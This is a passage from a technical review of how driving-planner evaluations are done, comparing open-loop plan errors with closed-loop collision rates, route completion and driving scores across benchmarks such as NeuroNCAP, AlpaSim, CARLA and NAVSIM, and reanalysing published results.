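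*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) adds a third label, dormant, for cases like the pedestrian at the kerb. A visible object is active if removing it over the previous two seconds would change the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration or heading. It is dormant if it has no such effect now but could have one within half a second by taking a single realistic action, such as stepping off the kerb. Other objects are distractors.

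Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, applied the labels to nuScenes scenes, and people reviewed every result. The reviewers corrected 46% of the 3,189 scenes, mostly by changing an object's label, most often from supposed cause to distractor. Two annotators also labelled 50 scenes independently. They agreed well on active objects and distractors, with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, at 0.87 and 0.91, but less well on dormant objects, at 0.63. The dormant label, which is meant to capture potential hazards, is therefore the least certain.

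The definition of "dormant" also excludes some hazards that drivers often leave room for, such as a pedestrian standing near a crossing and facing away from the road, or a parked car whose door might open.

Some of the benchmark's questions also come with a reference trajectory. A question states a change to the scene, such as a green light turning red, and the model has to plan a response. Chembu and colleagues had a language model choose the reference positions one by one, while software checked for collisions, lane position and feasible speeds. A final audit removed 177 of the 1,177 trajectories. The remaining 1,000 are plausible answers, but another safe plan could be several metres from the reference.

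These tests describe the change only in the question and leave the camera images the same, so they are not scene interventions in the usual sense. A planner that follows its cameras and ignores the text will fail even if it would respond correctly to a real red light. The results are better evidence of whether a model acts on a stated change than of how much it relies on the objects it sees.

The table shows the average error against the recorded path and the error against the reference after a change to the present scene. It also shows the share of all changed questions, including those about the past, for which the plan stayed essentially the same.

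| Model | Error, recorded scene | Error, changed scene | Plans that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDrive-VLA | 0.68 m | 2.90 m | 42.0% |
| RecogDrive | 1.19 m | 4.30 m | 89.0% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.31 m | 2.70 m | 34.0% |
| WiseAD | 2.91 m | 1.97 m | 17.5% |
| SimLingo | 4.65 m | 5.07 m | 80.4% |
| Orion | 8.10 m | 7.88 m | 98.7% |

WiseAD's plan changed meaningfully in the required direction in 48.7% of cases, compared with 20.1% for the next best model. However, its plans for the recorded scenes were much less accurate than UniDrive-VLA's.

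Chembu and colleagues classify the models by the ratio of the two errors. They describe models with a high ratio, including RecogDrive at 3.6, as swerving wildly. But RecogDrive's plan stayed the same for 89% of the questions. Its ratio is high because its original plans were accurate and the reference then moved away from them. So the ratio can't distinguish a planner that ignores the change from one that overreacts.

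They also describe six models as falling back on short, generic plans because their error on questions about the past was only 0.46 to 0.62 of their error on the recorded scene. But those questions cover 2 seconds, while the recorded-scene test covers 3. If a plan's error grows at a rate between linear and quadratic in time, the shorter horizon alone gives a ratio between about 0.7 and 0.5. Most of the drop could therefore come from the horizon, and measuring both errors over the same 2 seconds would show whether it does.

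## Collisions and route completion when the edited scene is driven

Comparing against a reference trajectory evaluates only a single plan. On the road, a planner replans several times a second, and the vehicle drives only the first part of each plan. To find out whether an edit affects a whole drive, a researcher has to run the planner closed-loop with and without the edit and compare the results.

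### How a plan change grows or fades

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical closed loop. Software renders the camera images for the vehicle's current position, the planner returns a trajectory, a controller turns the trajectory into steering and acceleration, and a simple vehicle model moves the car forward one step. The loop repeats from the new position until the vehicle crashes or the scenario ends.

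In the invented example scene, a single roadside billboard shortens the planner's 5-second trajectory from 50 m to 46 m, a deceleration of 0.32 m/s² if the braking is even. If the planner replans every half second, the vehicle loses only 4 cm and 0.16 m/s before the next plan takes over, and it soon regains its speed if that plan no longer slows for the billboard. But if a long row of billboards keeps the planner braking at the same rate for 10 seconds, the vehicle ends up 16 m behind where it would have been without them and loses about a third of its speed. The open-loop displacement at the start is 4 m in both cases.

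Planners trained only on recordings also lack examples of the results of their own mistakes. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, used both recordings and simulated drives to train a model that predicts the ego vehicle's path. They let the model steer itself off course for 2 seconds at a time and trained it to return to the recorded path. Compared with training on recordings alone, this lowered the collision rate by up to 27.0% on nuScenes and up to 79.5% at busy intersections in the DeepScenario data set. These are the best cases, but they suggest that accumulated errors cause many collisions. An edit can therefore lead to a collision even if the planner responded correctly to the edited object. Moving 20 cm sideways may put the vehicle in a position absent from the training data, and the planner may then drive badly near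 something else.

Other road users may also respond. If the vehicle brakes for an inserted pedestrian, a real driver behind would brake too, and a car waiting to turn might take the gap. A simulator reproduces this only if its traffic reacts to the ego vehicle.

### Collision rate, route completion and the driving score

The collision rate is usually the share of runs with at least one collision, although some studies report collisions per kilometre. An at-fault collision rate leaves out collisions that the ego vehicle probably didn't cause. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (Cho, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule from AlpaSim, NVIDIA's research simulator, which counts a collision as at fault if it involves the front or side of the ego vehicle. The rule is simple to apply but crude. It counts a collision against the planner when another car runs a red light and hits the ego vehicle's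 side, and it leaves out a rear-end collision that follows a needless emergency stop by the ego vehicle.

Route completion is the percentage of the planned route that the vehicle drives. The CARLA simulator's public leaderboard combines it with penalties in a driving score. Let $R_i$ be the route completion on route $i$, $n_{ij}$ the number of violations of type $j$ on that route, and $p_j$ the penalty factor for that type. Over $N$ routes,

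$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i P_i \qquad\qquad P_i = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_{ij}}$$

In the leaderboard's original rules, the penalty factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. *PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) describes the driving score as a weighted average of route completion and the penalty, but its results fit a product. The PlanT model, the predecessor of PlanT 2.0, had a route completion of 93.55% and an average penalty factor of 0.87. Their product is 81.4, and the reported driving score is 81.36.

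An edit can lower both the collision rate and the driving score. Suppose a planner completes ten routes and hits another vehicle once on five of them, always in the second half. Its collision rate is 50%, and its driving score is (5 × 100 + 5 × 60)/10 = 80. A researcher then adds a parked van halfway along each route, and the planner stops behind it until the simulator ends the run. The collision rate falls to zero, but route completion falls to 50% and the score to 50. If the van had stood nine tenths of the way along each route and all the collisions had happened beyond it, the same response from the planner would have raised the score to 90.

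Real planners can also collide less often but get a lower driving score. Renz and colleagues tested LAV and TransFuser, which both drive from camera and laser data, on a CARLA benchmark called Longest6. LAV hit other vehicles 0.84 times per kilometre and TransFuser 2.44 times. But LAV's driving score was 32.74, compared with 47.30 for TransFuser, mainly because LAV completed 70% of its routes and TransFuser 93%.

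Because the penalties multiply, preventing a collision raises the score less when more collisions remain. On a completed route, one collision with a vehicle lowers the score from 100 to 60, a second to 36 and a third to about 22. An edit that prevents the only collision adds 40 points, while one that reduces three collisions to two adds about 14.

### Matched runs and a run-to-run baseline

The closed-loop effect of an edit is the average difference in an outcome between matched runs. Let $Y_{s,k}$ be the outcome on the original scene $s$ with random seed $k$, and $Y'_{s,k}$ the outcome on the edited scene with the same seed and starting position. Over $S$ scenes and $K$ seeds,

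$$\Delta Y = \frac{1}{SK}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(Y'_{s,k} - Y_{s,k}\right)$$

The outcome can be a collision indicator (1 for a collision, 0 otherwise), route completion, impact speed or the driving score. In the van example, $\Delta Y$ is −0.5 for collisions and −30 for the driving score.

These differences can be positive or negative, so chance differences between runs cancel on average, unlike those in plan displacement. They no longer cancel if the researcher counts the scenes whose outcome changed. If the vehicle collides at random in 20% of runs, two independent runs of the same unedited scene have different outcomes 32% of the time. A change of outcome in a third of scenes would therefore not be evidence that the edit had an effect.

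An average over a few runs is also uncertain. When Renz and colleagues evaluated PlanT three times on the same routes, its driving score had a standard deviation of 6.54 points. The standard deviation was 1.34 for PlanCNN, a planner they built for comparison. Even with no edit to the scene, the difference between two single evaluations of PlanT would have a standard deviation of about 9 points.

Pairing runs by seed removes less of this noise than it does in open-loop tests. Once the vehicle brakes a moment earlier in the edited run, the simulator and planner apply the same random numbers to different situations, and the two drives can diverge for reasons largely unrelated to the edited object. A researcher therefore has to drive the original scenes again with new seeds and check that the edit changes the outcome by more than the new seeds do. Cercola and colleagues did this in their test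 with an inserted stopped car.

### An expert that sees one vehicle

In 2022, Renz and colleagues used closed-loop driving to test whether a planner identifies the vehicles that matter. They relied on a rule-based expert driver that has access to the simulator's internal data and brakes for one vehicle at a time. At every step, they ran the planner without carrying out its plan and gave each nearby vehicle a relevance score. The expert then drove while checking for collisions with the highest-scoring vehicle only. Their measure, the Relative Filtered Driving Score (RFDS), compares the result with normal driving by the expert:

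$$\mathrm{RFDS} = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{DS}(\text{expert sees only the top-ranked vehicle})}{\mathrm{DS}(\text{expert sees all vehicles})}$$

| Source of the ranking | RFDS |
|---|---|
| Distance, closest vehicle first | 29.13 ± 0.54 |
| PlanCNN, by how far removing a vehicle moves the plan | 82.83 ± 6.79 |
| PlanT, by attention weights | 96.82 ± 2.12 |

The expert's driving score with full vision was 76.91 on Longest6, so an RFDS of 96.82 corresponds to a driving score of about 74 and one of 29.13 to about 22. The low value for distance shows that the nearest vehicle is often the wrong one to watch. In one example, two nearby vehicles are pulling away quickly, and the ego vehicle would hit a slower one behind them.

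The PlanCNN figure shows that the vehicle with the largest leave-one-out effect, meaning the one whose removal changed the plan the most, was usually one the expert needed to see. Renz and colleagues applied each method to a different planner, so the 14-point gap between the planners doesn't show that attention is a better guide than removal. To compare the methods, they would have needed to rank PlanT's vehicles by removal too.

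A high RFDS also doesn't mean the planner drives safely. The expert does all the driving, so a planner could rank a braking car first, plan a path into it and still have an RFDS near 100. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez similarly criticize the test for evaluating PlanT's attention through the expert's ability to avoid collisions, without measuring how an object affects PlanT's own output. When they measured this directly for PlanT 2.0, attention was a much less reliable guide.

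The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look because the RFDS is closer to a test of recall than of precision. It falls if the ranking misses a vehicle the expert would have hit, but not if the ranking puts a harmless vehicle first when there is no danger, because the expert has no collision to avoid and drives on. In Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's data, attention also had high recall in simple scenes. With a loose threshold, it found 98.3% of the relevant objects on straight roads with one lane in each direction. When two objects mattered at once, it found only about 48% of them on multi-lane roads and at intersections. In one scene, two slow vehicles blocked both lanes, and attention picked out only the one in the ego vehicle's lane. An expert that brakes for one vehicle at a time could drive that scene safely without knowing about the other vehicle, even though both affected PlanT's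 plan.

### A road user on a collision course

*NeuroNCAP* takes its name and scoring from Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards cars up to five stars for crash safety. Each scenario starts from about 20 seconds of recorded nuScenes driving. Ljungbergh and colleagues trained a neural renderer, a network that learns a scene from its recording and can draw it from new viewpoints. They removed all moving road users and put one back on a path that would hit the ego vehicle after about 4 seconds if neither changed speed or direction. This target vehicle is stationary in the lane, approaching head-on or crossing from the side.

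The scenarios come from 14 recordings. Ljungbergh and colleagues ran each one 100 times with small random changes to the target's position, rotation and speed. Let $v_i$ be the relative speed at impact and $v_r$ the speed at which the two would have collided if the ego vehicle had done nothing. The score for a run is

$$\mathrm{NNS} = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if there is no collision} \\ 4\,\max(0,\ 1 - v_i/v_r) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

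In the invented example scene, the blind plan made without car A hits it at about 2.2 m/s, while a vehicle that didn't brake would hit it at 10 m/s. The plan would score 4 × (1 − 0.22), or about 3.1. A collision rate counts both crashes equally, although the one at 2.2 m/s is far less dangerous.

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD, two planners that drive from camera images, with and without a separate step that shifts the planned positions away from where the network expects other road users. They also tested a rule that keeps a constant speed and brakes if the network detects an object less than 2 seconds ahead in the vehicle's path. *PrismAD* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2026) later ran the benchmark on DiffusionDrive and on its own method, which divides planning among three sub-networks, combines their plans, and was fitted to both SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive.

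| Planner | Average score | Collision rate | Collision rate, stationary target |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.66 | 92.5% | 96.2% |
| UniAD | 0.73 | 88.6% | 87.8% |
| SparseDrive | 0.92 | 93.9% | – |
| PrismAD on SparseDrive | 1.83 | 82.0% | 72.4% |
| UniAD with correction step | 1.84 | 68.7% | 34.8% |
| Braking rule on UniAD's detections | 2.65 | 69.9% | 9.6% |
| VAD with correction step | 2.75 | 50.7% | 28.7% |
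| DiffusionDrive | 3.00 | 51.9% | 32.4% |
| PrismAD on DiffusionDrive | 3.28 | 44.1% | 21.8% |

The best planner in the table still crashed in 44.1% of runs, and it hit a stationary target more than twice as often as the braking rule from 2024 did. Ding and colleagues list UniAD's score without the correction step, 0.73. UniAD normally runs with that step, so its score with it, 1.84, is the fairer figure.

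The braking rule and the corrected UniAD had almost the same collision rate, but the rule's average score was 0.8 higher. The rule crashed in every head-on and side scenario, since braking alone can't avoid an oncoming car. Its head-on score of 1.80 implies that it hit the target at about 55% of the reference speed on average. UniAD without correction scored 0.10 in those scenarios. The 1.6% of collisions it avoided account for 0.08 of that score, so it barely slowed down in the others.

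The braking rule also helps explain UniAD's failures. The rule used UniAD's own detections, so UniAD had the information it needed to stop for a stationary car but didn't use it in its plan. UniAD correctly located the stationary target in at least 97% of cases when the target was 5 to 25 m away. Deleting the target from the network's internal list of objects would probably have changed the plan very little, even though the target was the most important object in the scene.

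A reasonable change to a plan can go wrong when the vehicle follows the plan. The correction step moves each planned position separately, and it sometimes pushed the later positions to the far side of the target. The vehicle then steered towards the target and accelerated just before the impact.

*NeuroNCAP* does not run each scenario without the target for comparison. Its reference speed $v_r$ assumes that the vehicle would otherwise have kept its speed and direction, but a planner may slow down or turn regardless of the target. This could inflate DiffusionDrive's score if the version Ding and colleagues tested plans short trajectories, as the version in Yang and colleagues' study did. Rerunning each scenario with the target removed would show how much of the score is a response to the target.

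### Groundedness and collisions in AlpaSim

Cho and colleagues study whether a model that reasons correctly about a road user also drives safely around it. They call a model's reasoning grounded if it correctly identifies the road users that matter and where they are. Their model, GroundAct, writes a short text about the scene before planning. When the text mentions a road user, the model inserts a reference to its internal record of that road user's position and motion. A correction module then estimates how close the plan would come to the referenced road users and adjusts the plan if it predicts a conflict.

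Each of eight models drove 913 AlpaSim scenes once. GroundAct made the most progress along the recorded route (0.752, where 1 is the full length) and had an at-fault collision in 10.5% of scenes. Alpamayo 2 Super, which is nearly nine times as large, made less progress (0.713) but had fewer at-fault collisions (8.4%). Three models that Cho and colleagues built on the same base network and trained on the same recordings as GroundAct had at-fault collisions in 11.8% to 19.3% of scenes.

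These results compare whole models and don't link the influence of any object to a collision. GroundAct's advantage over the other three could come from the references, the correction module or how the components work together. The differences are also uncertain because each scene was run only once. The collision rates of GroundAct and Alpamayo 2 Super differ by about 19 scenes out of 913, which is roughly 1.5 standard errors if the two sets of runs are independent.

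The closest evidence for a link comes from a test in which Cho and colleagues changed the references and measured collisions. The table shows how many percentage points the collision rate rose compared with GroundAct's own choice of references.

| Road user given to the correction module | High-risk scenes | Unusual scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | +4.54 | +7.03 |
| A distractor of the same class at a similar distance | +3.15 | +7.67 |
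| The nearest road user | +1.43 | +2.61 |
| The one with the highest predicted risk | +1.26 | +1.51 |

Giving the correction module the wrong road user was about as harmful as giving it none, at least in the unusual scenes. The distractors are a good control because they match the original in class and distance but stay at least 1 m from the planned path. Cho and colleagues note that the results don't show that choosing road users through reasoning is safer than using the simpler rules in the last two rows.

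However, all these collisions are open-loop. Cho and colleagues checked whether the planned path overlapped the recorded positions of other road users and never drove the altered plans. Their "transfer gap", the share of plans that collide even though the model's reasoning about the road user was correct, is also open-loop. The test also leaves the road user in the camera images and the rest of the network, so it measures how much the plan depends on the correction module's information, not the effect of removing the road user from the scene.

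A closed-loop version would drive the same 913 scenes with the references blocked or replaced by distractors, which would show whether the correction module prevents collisions over a whole drive. To measure reliance on the road users themselves, the researchers would also have to remove each one from the simulation and drive the scene again. They could then check whether the road users that affected the plan most were also the ones whose presence changed the collision rate.

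### Traffic that doesn't react

Many closed-loop tests use log replay, in which other road users follow their recorded paths regardless of what the ego vehicle does. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recreates 800 traffic scenes from 15 Beijing intersections in CARLA. It uses log replay because reactive models for many road users at once take a lot of computing power, can behave unstably at dense intersections and have no agreed test of realism.

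Yadav and Meisen point out that a planner can exploit log replay by waiting for a gap in the recorded traffic, without negotiating with other road users. They trained their model with a mixture of reactive and replayed road users but tested it on log replay, because with reactive traffic the result would depend partly on the quality of the traffic model.

Log replay causes particular problems when a researcher edits the scene. If the researcher removes a car that had braked, the recorded car behind it still brakes for the empty space. If the researcher inserts a parked car, replayed vehicles may drive straight through it. When the ego vehicle correctly stops for the inserted car, a replayed car may hit the ego vehicle from behind. Excluding rear-end collisions from the collision count solves only part of this problem. Cho and colleagues end the measured part of an AlpaSim run at the first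 collision of any kind, so such a collision would still reduce progress.

*NeuroNCAP* avoids these conflicts by removing all other moving road users. But the target doesn't react either, and an oncoming driver who saw the ego vehicle swerve would often swerve or brake too. The scenarios also leave out situations in which a car beside the ego vehicle keeps it from steering around the target.

### Rare collisions and mixed causes

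A planner that drives reasonably well seldom collides, so adding or removing an object in an ordinary scene usually leaves the collision count at zero. Even a large effect on safety can therefore go unnoticed. If an edit doubles the collision rate from 2% to 4%, 100 matched runs would give about two collisions without the edit and four with it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

*NeuroNCAP* deals with this by making a collision likely in every run. Its results describe emergencies, so a planner's collision rate there isn't an estimate of how often it would crash in normal driving. Another solution is to record outcomes that vary in every run, such as the smallest clearance or the impact speed. Averages of these outcomes can still mislead, because a planner can keep a wide distance in most scenes and crash in a few. In AlpaSim, Alpamayo-R1's smallest distance to another road user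 averaged 4.65 m, compared with 3.72 m for Alpamayo 2 Super, but its at-fault collision rate was nearly twice as high (15.6% against 8.4%).

A single score can also hide why an outcome changed. In AlpaSim, progress can fall because the vehicle stopped, hit something, left the road or strayed at least 4 m from the recorded path, though straying that far could be a safe detour around an inserted obstacle. In CARLA, an edit that makes the vehicle wait longer at a junction can change which cars it meets later, so the edit may lead to a collision several hundred metres further on that isn't a response to the edited object. Separately reporting collisions, completion and the first event that ended each run makes these cases easier to recognise.

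### The gap between simulator and road

Ljungbergh and colleagues replayed the original recordings to measure how much their rendered images changed the planners' behavior. Over 3 seconds, UniAD's average error against the human path was 1.16 m on real images and 1.24 m on rendered ones. VAD's error rose from 1.01 m to 1.16 m, and its detection score fell from 0.449 to 0.413. These gaps are too small to explain collision rates of around 90%, especially since the braking rule worked well on detections from the same images.

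However, the comparison covers the recorded drives, where the renderer has real images from almost the same viewpoints. In the crash scenarios, the vehicle can move far from the recorded path and come very close to the target, and both cause visible faults in the images. The renderer handles only rigid objects, so it can't draw pedestrians. The vehicle model also leaves out friction, suspension and control delays, which matter most in the emergency manoeuvres that the benchmark tests.

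Comparing matched runs removes some of this error, since both versions of a scene share the same renderer and vehicle model. It doesn't remove faults introduced by the edit, such as a badly drawn target. The closed-loop equivalent of painting over an empty patch of road is to insert the same target at a similar distance but well clear of the vehicle's path. If the planner brakes for that too, its braking in the crash scenario may be a response to the target's appearance rather than the risk of collision.

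## Whether open-loop measures predict closed-loop driving

Closed-loop tests take a lot of resources, so most studies that edit scenes measure only the model's plan. Researchers have long asked whether such measurements can substitute for closed-loop tests, but they have mostly compared whole models, checking whether those that score better on recordings also drive better.

### Steering error and completed trips

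Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer a car in CARLA from camera images. The networks differed in depth, loss function, amount of training data (0.2 to 80 hours) and other settings, and the researchers tested each one at eleven points during training. For the open-loop measure, they calculated the mean squared error between the network's steering angle and the expert driver's. For the closed-loop measure, they had the network attempt 25 trips through traffic and counted the successes.

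In a town and weather that the networks had not seen in training, the correlation between steering error and success rate was only 0.39 in absolute value. This figure covers only the half of the models with the lowest error. Leaving out the worst models usually lowers a correlation, so the figure applies to choosing among reasonable models, not to identifying very poor ones. In one comparison, balancing the training data between straight driving and turns raised the success rate from 36% to 56% but left the error almost unchanged (0.0065 before, 0.0066 after).

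Adding side cameras raised the correlation more than changing the formula did. The correlation rose to 0.54 with recordings in which noise had disturbed the expert's steering, and to 0.77 with images from three cameras, two facing 30 degrees to the side. A side camera shows roughly what a car would see after turning off its path, so the test includes recovering from a mistake. On the ordinary front-camera recordings, the best alternative formula, which only checks whether the network steers left, right or straight, reached 0.65.

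Codevilla and colleagues also tried using the error to pick a model. In 12 comparisons of two to four models each, the model with the lowest squared error drove best six times. Picking at random would have been right about four times. The model with the lowest error relative to the size of the expert's steering angle drove best ten times.

The closed-loop measures didn't fully agree with each other either. The correlation between the average share of the route covered and the distance driven between infractions was 0.44, so no open-loop measure could have predicted both closely.

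### Scores that need no cameras

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) studied this question on nuPlan in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that the study found no meaningful correlation between closed-loop driving quality and average or final displacement error (ADE or FDE) from the human path. They add that the top open-loop entry in the 2023 nuPlan Challenge drove poorly in closed loop. The explanations they cite are errors that build up over a drive, recorded traffic that doesn't react, and situations missing from the training data.

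A year later, *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, by Li, Yu and colleagues, showed that a planner needs little information about the scene to get a good open-loop score on nuScenes. Their Ego-MLP, a small network, receives the vehicle's speed, acceleration, turning rate and route command, but no camera images. The table compares it with two camera-based planners, each with and without access to the vehicle's own motion. The errors are distances from the human path averaged over 1, 2 and 3 seconds, and the last column shows how often the planned path crossed a road edge.

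| Planner | Average error | Collisions | Road edge crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep current speed and direction | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| UniAD without own motion | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD with own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD without own motion | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD with own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |

Ego-MLP had the lowest error in the table, and even a rule that carries straight on beat both camera-based planners that were not given the vehicle's own motion. Li and colleagues attribute this to the data, since the vehicle drives straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes. When they added artificial snow to VAD's images, its detection score fell from 45.5 to 36.1, but its planning error rose only from 0.37 m to 0.45 m and its collision rate hardly changed. With blank images, its object detection failed completely,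 but its planning got only slightly worse.

The road-edge column distinguishes planners with similar errors. Ego-MLP crossed a road edge almost twice as often as UniAD with access to its own motion. An open-loop score may therefore predict driving poorly because of what it measures, and a different calculation on the same plans may do better. Distance from the human path is an especially weak measure for edited scenes, since it also barely changed when researchers removed pedestrians or masked the objects they had flagged.

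### Eight methods on two benchmarks

The NAVSIM benchmark scores a single 4-second plan for safety and progress instead of its distance from a human path. Its original score, PDMS, is

$$\mathrm{PDMS} = \mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}+5\,\mathrm{EP}}{12}$$

NC drops when the plan causes a collision, and DAC drops when the plan leaves the drivable area. The rest of the score is a weighted average of time to collision (TTC), comfort (C) and ego progress (EP), which is how far the car travels relative to how far it could safely have gone. Other road users follow their recorded paths.

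Wang and colleagues asked whether this score predicts the driving score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short CARLA routes with reactive traffic. They gathered published results for 15 methods, eight of which had complete results on both benchmarks, and ran no planners themselves.

| Method | PDMS | Collision metric | Ego progress | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
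| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation with the driving score was 0.90 for PDMS, 0.83 for ego progress and 0.45 for the collision metric. For an older measure, distance from the human path, the paper reports a correlation of −0.36 across seven methods under a stricter version of the Bench2Drive rules, but the values in its table give −0.14. A useful error measure would have a correlation close to −1, and with seven methods neither figure can be distinguished from zero.

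The correlation of 0.90 for PDMS is good evidence that it separates weak methods from strong ones, but much weaker evidence about finer distinctions. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 0.98 for PDMS, 0.3 to 0.97 for ego progress and −0.4 to 0.9 for the collision metric, so these data are not enough to show that one predicts better than another. Ego progress has a correlation of 0.83 rather than 0.90 because of two near-ties. Hydra-MDP and UniAD differ by 0.1 points in ego progress, as do WoTE and Hydra-NeXt. If both pairs were in the opposite order, the two correlations would be equal.

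The low correlation for the collision metric depends heavily on SafeDrive, which ranks first on that metric but only fifth on driving score. Without SafeDrive, the correlation rises from 0.45 to 0.67. All eight methods also score between 97.8 and 99.5 on the metric, and differences that small can easily be noise. So the result doesn't show that collisions in open-loop plans are uninformative in general.

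Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's position to its caution, which they think lost it points for driving too slowly. But they also say that the Bench2Drive rules used for these eight results exclude slow driving from the driving score and relax the time limit. They give no breakdown of SafeDrive's penalties, so their explanation is a guess.

Closed-loop scores are also noisy. By one estimate, driving score varies by about 5 points between runs of the same model, and most published results come from a single run. SafeDrive is 5.1 points ahead of WoTE and VADv2 is 2.3 ahead of Hydra-NeXt, so a second run could reverse either order.

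The strong result is for NAVSIM's older score and may not hold for its extended score, EPDMS, which adds rules on traffic lights, lane keeping and driving direction. Five of the 15 methods have both an EPDMS and a Bench2Drive driving score, and the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.40. Five methods are too few to show much.

A high correlation across published methods can also come from progress in the field. Later methods tend to have larger networks and better training, which improve both open-loop and closed-loop scores whether or not one predicts the other. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the eight methods differ in their networks and sensors. They cite work at Waymo that found a regular relationship between open-loop loss and closed-loop failures within one family of networks, and say that the relationship did not hold across families.

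### Where the gap comes from

*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies why planners with high open-loop scores drive badly. It loads scenes from CARLA, Waymo, nuScenes and nuPlan into one simulator and uses the same vehicle model and controller for every planner. The paper attributes the gap between scores and driving to two causes.

The first is that the simulator's images differ from those in the training data. To isolate this effect, the researchers kept the vehicle's motion fixed and changed only the type of image. The plans moved much further from the expert's path. The researchers then trained a small network to convert the planner's internal representation of the unfamiliar images into the kind it produces for familiar ones, and this recovered most of the lost performance.

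They consider the second cause more important. Training scores a whole trajectory as if the vehicle would follow it to the end and other road users would never react. In their experiments, the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell sharply once the simulated drive lasted longer than the planner's horizon.

To reduce this mismatch, Zhao and colleagues changed how the system chose among its candidate trajectories, without changing the planner's weights. The system scored each candidate only over the period the plan covered, and kept the previous plan unless a new one scored higher. Combined with the image correction, these changes raised DiffusionDrive's driving score in reactive traffic from 45.3 to 62.7, and that of RAP, another planner trained for NAVSIM, from 60.0 to 79.1. Some of these gains may come from the image correction, but a separate comparison found that both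 changes to plan selection helped.

The driving score here is the share of the route completed multiplied by the average over time of a score close to EPDMS. The closed-loop measure therefore contains much of the open-loop one, so some agreement on short drives is expected by construction. Much of the improvement also came from progress. For DiffusionDriveV2, route completion rose from 45.9% to 67.9%, while the collision metric rose only from 94.6 to 96.1. This may partly explain why ego progress did so well in the comparison with Bench2Drive, whose score also multiplies by route completion. Because both driving scores depend on how far the vehicle gets, a metric can partly predict them without predicting collisions.

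The ranking of two planners can also reverse between open-loop and closed-loop tests. On 783 Singapore scenes from NAVSIM, Yang and colleagues measured an open-loop EPDMS of 0.652 for DiffusionDriveV2 and 0.535 for the original DiffusionDrive. In closed-loop tests with reactive traffic on BridgeSim, DiffusionDriveV2 did worse, scoring 31.9 to the original's 45.3. The comparison is rough because the scenes differ.

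Closed-loop rankings can also depend on the test environment. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of how to choose among trained models for a given vehicle or robot, reports that changing only the environment altered the ranking of a group of closed-loop planners by more than noise could explain. A measure that predicts driving in CARLA may therefore not predict driving in a simulator built from real recordings.

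### Testing from nearby positions

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025) proposes a method between open-loop and closed-loop testing. It renders additional images in advance, from positions the vehicle might reach if it strayed from the recorded drive, and scores the planner's plans from those positions as well. The test takes little compute because the planner never drives through a simulation, but it still checks whether the planner can cope with starting off course, as the side cameras did in 2018.

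*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* reports that its method correlates strongly with closed-loop simulation, but does not test how well it predicts driving on real roads. The paper's conclusion also includes a warning that using human driving to filter out false alarms can hide a real failure when the human driver makes a mistake. EPDMS uses such a filter, which removes the penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver broke it in the same scene.

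Images from nearby positions would address one weakness of open-loop tests of scene interventions. A researcher could remove a pedestrian from the recorded view and from several views slightly off course, then check whether the effect on the plan persists. This would still measure plans rather than driving, and the correlation that Cao and colleagues report is for the scores of whole planners, not the effects of interventions.

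### Agreement across models and agreement across edits

In all these studies, each data point is a model, or a model at one stage of training, so a high correlation means that models with better open-loop scores tend to drive better. Someone who edits scenes needs to compare different edits on the same planner. For example, if removing one object moves the plan by 4 m and removing another moves it by 1 m, they need to know whether the first object matters more to how the planner drives.

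The two kinds of agreement can differ completely. The table gives invented results for three planners. Each displacement is the distance the plan moves when an object is removed. The extra collisions are the percentage-point rise in the closed-loop collision rate when the object stays on the road but the planner can't see it.

| | Edit 1 | Edit 2 | Edit 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A, displacement | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m | 2 m |
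| Planner A, extra collisions | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Planner B, displacement | 4 m | 5 m | 6 m | 5 m |
| Planner B, extra collisions | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Planner C, displacement | 7 m | 8 m | 9 m | 8 m |
| Planner C, extra collisions | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

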